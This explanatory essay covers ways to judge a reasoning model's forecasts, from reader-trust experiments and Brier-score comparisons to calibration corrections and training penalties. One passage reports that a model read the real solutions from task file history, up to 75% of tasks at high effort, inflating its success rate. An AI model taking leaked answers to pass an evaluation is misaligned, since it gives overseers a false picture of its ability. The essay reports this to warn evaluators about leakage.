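A reasoning model's forecast often comes with its chain of thought or a summary of it, and many users will read that text to decide whether to trust the forecast. Experiments on readers suggest this is a weak check. Scoring the model's past forecasts works better, and a few useful tests don't require knowing any outcomes.

### How explanations affect readers

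Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions were right, with each person judging 40 answers. For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Depending on the model, a typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words and a typical short one had 24 to 34. The shortest kind gave only the model's level of confidence, without reasons.

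People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve for their confidence was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out information that the models had. People did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", and their confidence was better calibrated in the subset of judgments where the wording matched the model's internal probability.

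Those models are now old, and they wrote their explanations after choosing an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested real chains of thought from DeepSeek R1. Participants judged the model's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems, which most of them couldn't solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

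| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing a chain of thought made people more likely to accept right answers but not wrong ones, although the paper concludes that chains of thought persuade people either way. People who saw arguments both for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often. This fits Koriat and colleagues' finding that people benefited from writing a reason against their own answer. But each group in Palod's study judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in mistaken acceptance from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

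In a larger experiment, people who saw a model's full chain of thought performed worse. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people answer ten questions like those in the American law school admission test, with help from a model that got five of them right. People who saw only the model's answers got 6.18 right on average, those who also saw a summary of its reasoning got 6.11, and those who saw the full chain of thought got 5.46.

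The full-chain group was also the most overconfident, but only because it scored lower. Its members thought they had got 7.91 right on average, almost the same as the 7.92 in the answer-only group. The chain of thought may not have caused the lower score, because the full-chain group also used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5, and had to press a button to see the final answer. Summaries and bare answers are easier to compare because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale without improving scores.

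Explanations don't always change confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment with about 200 people, found no effect from explaining either the system's verdict or its uncertainty. Readers also notice some mistakes. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), a study of 68 people, correct reasoning raised trust more than incorrect reasoning did. But *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing steps were the hardest flaw to detect, and that readers who overlooked a flaw kept trusting the model.

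Hesitation in the text isn't a reliable sign of error either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models. Training models to reason made them express uncertainty more often, but these expressions were often unrelated to whether the answer was right. In other cases they were more common with wrong answers, so hedging can be a warning sign on some tasks, but a user would have to find out which ones.

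### Comparing the model with simple alternatives

A user can first check whether the model predicts better than the base rate. If similar events happened 30% of the time in the past and the rate stays the same, forecasting 30% every time gives a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model that scores 0.20 is only slightly better, so its forecasts may contain very little information about individual cases, however good its explanations are.

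When the cases share a set of cues, an equal-weight formula is a harder test. Suppose a company wants to know which projects will finish late. It could put three cues on a common scale, such as the team's past delays, the number of suppliers and the share of new staff, and add them up. It could then sort past projects by their totals into three equal groups and use each group's share of late projects as the forecast for new projects with similar totals. If the model scores 0.18 and the formula 0.17, where lower is better, the model has some useful knowledge but not enough to justify using it over the formula. One-off questions about politics rarely share cues, so a prediction market's price may be the best comparison for them.

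The model must make its forecasts before the outcomes are known. A model tested on past events may have learned the outcomes in training or may find them through a search. Even a search limited to earlier dates can reveal what happened later, because publishers update old articles. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoided search engines for this reason in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*.

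Leaks can also distort comparisons between effort levels. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested models on software tasks whose file history contained the real solutions. GPT-5.6-sol read the solution on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. A forecasting test on past events could similarly make high effort look better than it is, because the model searches more and finds more leaked outcomes. The safest method is to run the model at every effort level before the outcomes are known, store the forecasts and score them later.

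### Is high effort worth it?

Suppose a user runs a model at low and high effort on the same 200 questions and waits for them to resolve. High effort improves the average Brier score by 0.01. For each question, the user subtracts the high-effort score from the low-effort score, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.12. The 95% interval for the average improvement is

0.01 ± 1.96 × 0.12 / √200 = 0.01 ± 0.017.

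The true effect could be anything from a loss of 0.007 to a gain of 0.027, so the test doesn't show whether high effort helps. It does suggest that a large loss is unlikely, so a user who pays little for high effort could reasonably keep using it.

Using the same questions for both levels makes the test much more precise. Some questions are hard at any effort level, and subtracting one score from the other on each question removes most of that variation in difficulty. If the user had used a separate set of 200 questions for each level, and the scores at each level had a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval would have been about ±0.05.

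To narrow the interval to ±0.01, the user would need

(1.96 × 0.12 / 0.01)² ≈ 550 questions.

If the true gain is exactly 0.01, a test with 550 questions will detect it only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 0.01 as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,130 questions.

These figures assume that the questions are unrelated. Forecasts for five questions about the same election are likely to be accurate or inaccurate together. If the 200 questions came in groups of five, and the differences within each group had a correlation of .3, the test would be about as informative as one with 91 unrelated questions, and the interval would widen to about ±0.025.

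Comparing single runs case by case can be even more misleading. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol on 89 computer tasks, once at high effort and once at extra-high effort. At extra-high effort, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73. In a separate test with four runs, such reversals happened about as often as chance would produce, so the fall isn't good evidence that extra effort did harm.

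The extra cost was more certain, with the highest effort level costing up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every level. Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and increasing it only when an answer fails a check. A forecaster can't do this because the answer can't be checked until the event happens. But Sarfati and colleagues found that forced answers may identify some questions where the model can skip its reasoning.

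### Measuring noise and averaging it away

A user can measure noise without waiting for any outcomes by asking the same question several times in separate conversations. Suppose the answers to a typical question have a standard deviation of *s*. If the runs are independent, averaging *k* of them lowers the expected Brier score by

*s*² × (1 − 1/*k*).

If forecasts vary by 8 percentage points (*s* = 0.08), averaging five runs improves the score by about 0.005. If they vary by 15 points, the improvement is 0.018, which is larger than the gain from high effort in the example above. A user can therefore calculate the benefit of averaging before paying for it, and decide how many runs to use. Five runs already provide 80% of the possible benefit.

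As with human judges, averaging a model's answers removes noise but not shared errors, so it helps little when the answers barely vary. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model rate its confidence in the same answer several times and averaged the ratings. The Brier score improved only modestly because the model usually gave similar numbers each time. Choosing a less random setting is not a substitute for averaging, since it may not improve calibration. Sarfati and colleagues ran the smaller Eternis forecaster ten times per question at each of ten randomness settings and found it overconfident across the range.

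When the answers are names or categories instead of probabilities, a user can take a vote among the model's answers. Damani and colleagues got better results by weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence than by counting votes equally. They had trained that model to state its confidence accurately, so weighted voting may work less well with a model that reports high confidence in every answer.

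### Finding the model's weights

A user can also test a model without outcome data by changing one cue and seeing how far the forecast moves. They might describe a project with two suppliers, then the same project with six, and compare the average forecasts. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as the color of the office walls, should make no difference. Running the test at low and high effort can show whether longer reasoning shifts weight from strong cues to weak ones, as it did when Claude Opus 4 predicted grades.

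Noise makes single comparisons unreliable here too. If forecasts vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, five runs of each version give a 95% interval of about ±10 points for the effect of a cue. Narrowing it to ±3 points takes about 55 runs of each version. Spreading those runs over 55 projects is better, because a cue may matter in some cases and not others.

Changing one fact can also create an impossible case. For example, adding two hours of study to a student's full 24-hour schedule would make a 26-hour day. A user can instead fit a linear rule to the model's forecasts for many real cases, as Goldberg did with clinical psychologists' judgments.

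The user can then check the weights, ideally against past outcomes, though published research can at least show whether a cue should raise or lower the forecast. If the weights are wrong, the user can add worked cases to the prompt, or ask the model only to score each cue and then combine the scores with a formula.

### Keeping a record of overrides

People who overrule a formula or a model should record the original forecast, their own number and their reason before the outcome is known. Suppose a formula gives a 20% chance of delay and a manager changes it to 40%. If the delay happens, the squared error falls by 0.28, from 0.64 to 0.36. If it doesn't, the error rises by 0.12, from 0.04 to 0.16. The change reduces the error on average if the true chance is above 30%, halfway between the two forecasts. As in the earlier arithmetic for reversing yes-or-no answers, being right occasionally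 isn't enough to make overruling the forecast more accurate on average.

A short record gives only a rough estimate of the average effect of overrides. With 50 overrides and a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval is about ±0.055. If a manager separates the record by reason, such as "new information" and "seems too low", there will be even fewer cases of each.

Seeing a model's reasoning may make people less willing to use what only they know. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict which job candidates a formula would hire. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula, and they knew the AI didn't have it.

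The additional rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw only the AI's recommendation, 16.2 for those who also saw brief reasoning, and 15.0 for those who saw long reasoning. With the additional rating, people agreed with the AI 77% of the time when they saw no reasoning and about 81% or 82% when they saw some. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference.

The gain may be smaller partly because the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates. Still, the higher agreement is a concern when the person has a decisive fact that the AI lacks. Writing down a forecast first doesn't fully prevent this problem, since everyone in the experiment made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. But the person can score that forecast later to see whether they would have done better by keeping it.

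### Starting from a calculated probability

A structured method published in September 2026 builds this kind of record into the forecast itself. Cao and colleagues call it AuditForecast. For a question about whether a share will close above a certain price, the model chooses a standard formula for price movements, searches for the inputs and calculates a starting probability. It then looks for relevant facts that the formula leaves out, merges any that overlap, and gives each a multiplier. The final odds are

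*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀) × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × …,

where *p*₀ is the starting probability and the *m*s are the multipliers. For example, a starting probability of 30% means odds of 0.43. If one fact multiplies the odds by 1.5 and another by 0.8, they become 0.51, which is a probability of 34%.

The table shows GPT-5.4's Brier scores with this method and with the simpler search-and-reason method. FutureX is a collection of forecasting questions from several sources.

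| Questions | Simple method | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| FutureX | 0.127 | 0.092 | – |

The method mainly addresses wrongly weighted evidence, since it stops the model from counting the same fact twice or letting a vivid story replace a calculation. Its benefits depend on the question and the model. On Polymarket's sports questions, GPT-5.4's score barely changed (0.254 to 0.252), and GPT-5.4-mini gained almost nothing on FutureX. Many of the other questions were about share or cryptocurrency prices, for which good formulas already exist, so the method may help less with a question such as who will become prime minister.

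Because AuditForecast records each step, Cao and colleagues could score the adjustments separately from the starting probabilities. On 369 questions about whether a value would pass some threshold, the adjustments improved the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.094. In a closer look at share prices, 73% of adjustments went in the right direction, and the model overstated the effect of a fact much more often than it understated it. Another language model judged the direction and size of these adjustments after learning the outcomes, so hindsight may have influenced those judgments, though not the Brier scores.

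They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Every removal made the score worse, but only by 0.004 to 0.006, and the test's 37 events are too few to identify the useful parts.

### Correcting overconfidence with past results

If a model's 90% forecasts come true only 75% of the time, a user can adjust its future forecasts. One common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to past forecasts and outcomes:

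ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is the model's forecast and *p*′ the corrected one. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.6, a forecast of 95% becomes 85% and a forecast of 70% becomes 62%. The correction addresses overconfidence and can also fix forecasts that are too high or too low overall. When *b* is positive, it doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so it can't fix bad rankings caused by wrong weights.

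A single correction may not suit every subject. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CHAIN* that calibration errors differ between subjects and types of question. A model might be overconfident about elections and underconfident about product launches, and a correction fitted to both could make one of them worse. Fitting a separate correction for each subject requires more outcomes. If a model gives 20 events a 90% chance and 15 of them happen, the 95% interval for the true rate is 75% plus or minus about 19 points. With 100 such forecasts and 75 events happening, the margin is about 8 points.

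### Training with a penalty for false confidence

Developers can address overconfidence during training. The usual method gives a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty from that point. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, its average reward is

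*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states the actual probability that it is right. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other question sets. For one comparison, they used a second language model, trained on past answers, to estimate whether each new answer was right.

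| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other questions: right | Other questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Points for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Points minus the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Both remedies nearly removed the calibration error on familiar questions, but much of it remained on unfamiliar ones. An error of 0.21 is still large, so a user can't assume that a model trained this way on one subject is well calibrated on another.

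The experiment also found that reasoning about uncertainty improved calibration, but training made a much larger difference. Without its written analysis of how sure it should be, the trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the same kind of analysis to the model trained only on right answers lowered its error just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

Those questions had known answers, but Chandak and colleagues applied a similar reward to predictions of real events. Prediction markets have too few questions to train on, and most are yes-or-no, so a model that reasons badly would often be rewarded for a lucky guess. They therefore used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into roughly 52,000 short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister.

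They found that rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration. Their Brier-based reward, which is equivalent to the combined reward above, discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns at most 0.1² = 0.01 on average, hardly more than not trying. They therefore added a further reward for accuracy. The resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration on events from May to August 2025.

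Training on outcomes can improve a model's weights as well as its calibration, since it rewards whatever reasoning led to good forecasts, but it guarantees neither. Eternis trained its forecaster on the same set of questions, and the smaller version was still overconfident. Most users can't train a model themselves, but they have reason to ask how a forecasting model was trained and to check its calibration regardless.

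### When there are too few outcomes

Many important forecasts can't be checked in time. A government asking about the next twenty years, or a company that makes one large acquisition in a decade, will never collect 550 outcomes. With 20 resolved questions and the same standard deviation as before, the interval for the difference between effort levels is about ±0.05, which is too wide to detect a gain of 0.01. These users also can't recalibrate the forecasts or train a model on their own results.

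Checking forecasts of rare events takes even more data. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none happens. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because the chance of seeing no disasters is 37% if the true rate is 1% and still 13% if the true rate is 2%, twice the forecast.

In these cases, a user can still measure noise and change cues. They can also ask separately for the probability of each of several mutually exclusive outcomes. If the total exceeds 100%, the model has made the same error as Tetlock's specialists did with their scenarios. Damani and colleagues found such totals on unfamiliar questions even after training a model with the Brier penalty. Probabilities that add up to 100% can still all be wrong.

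Another option is to score the model on related questions that resolve sooner, such as quarterly sales instead of the success of a ten-year investment. Good scores would be encouraging but deserve limited weight, given the calibration errors on unfamiliar questions. For the long-range forecast, the user should start from a base rate and move far from it only for a specific reason.
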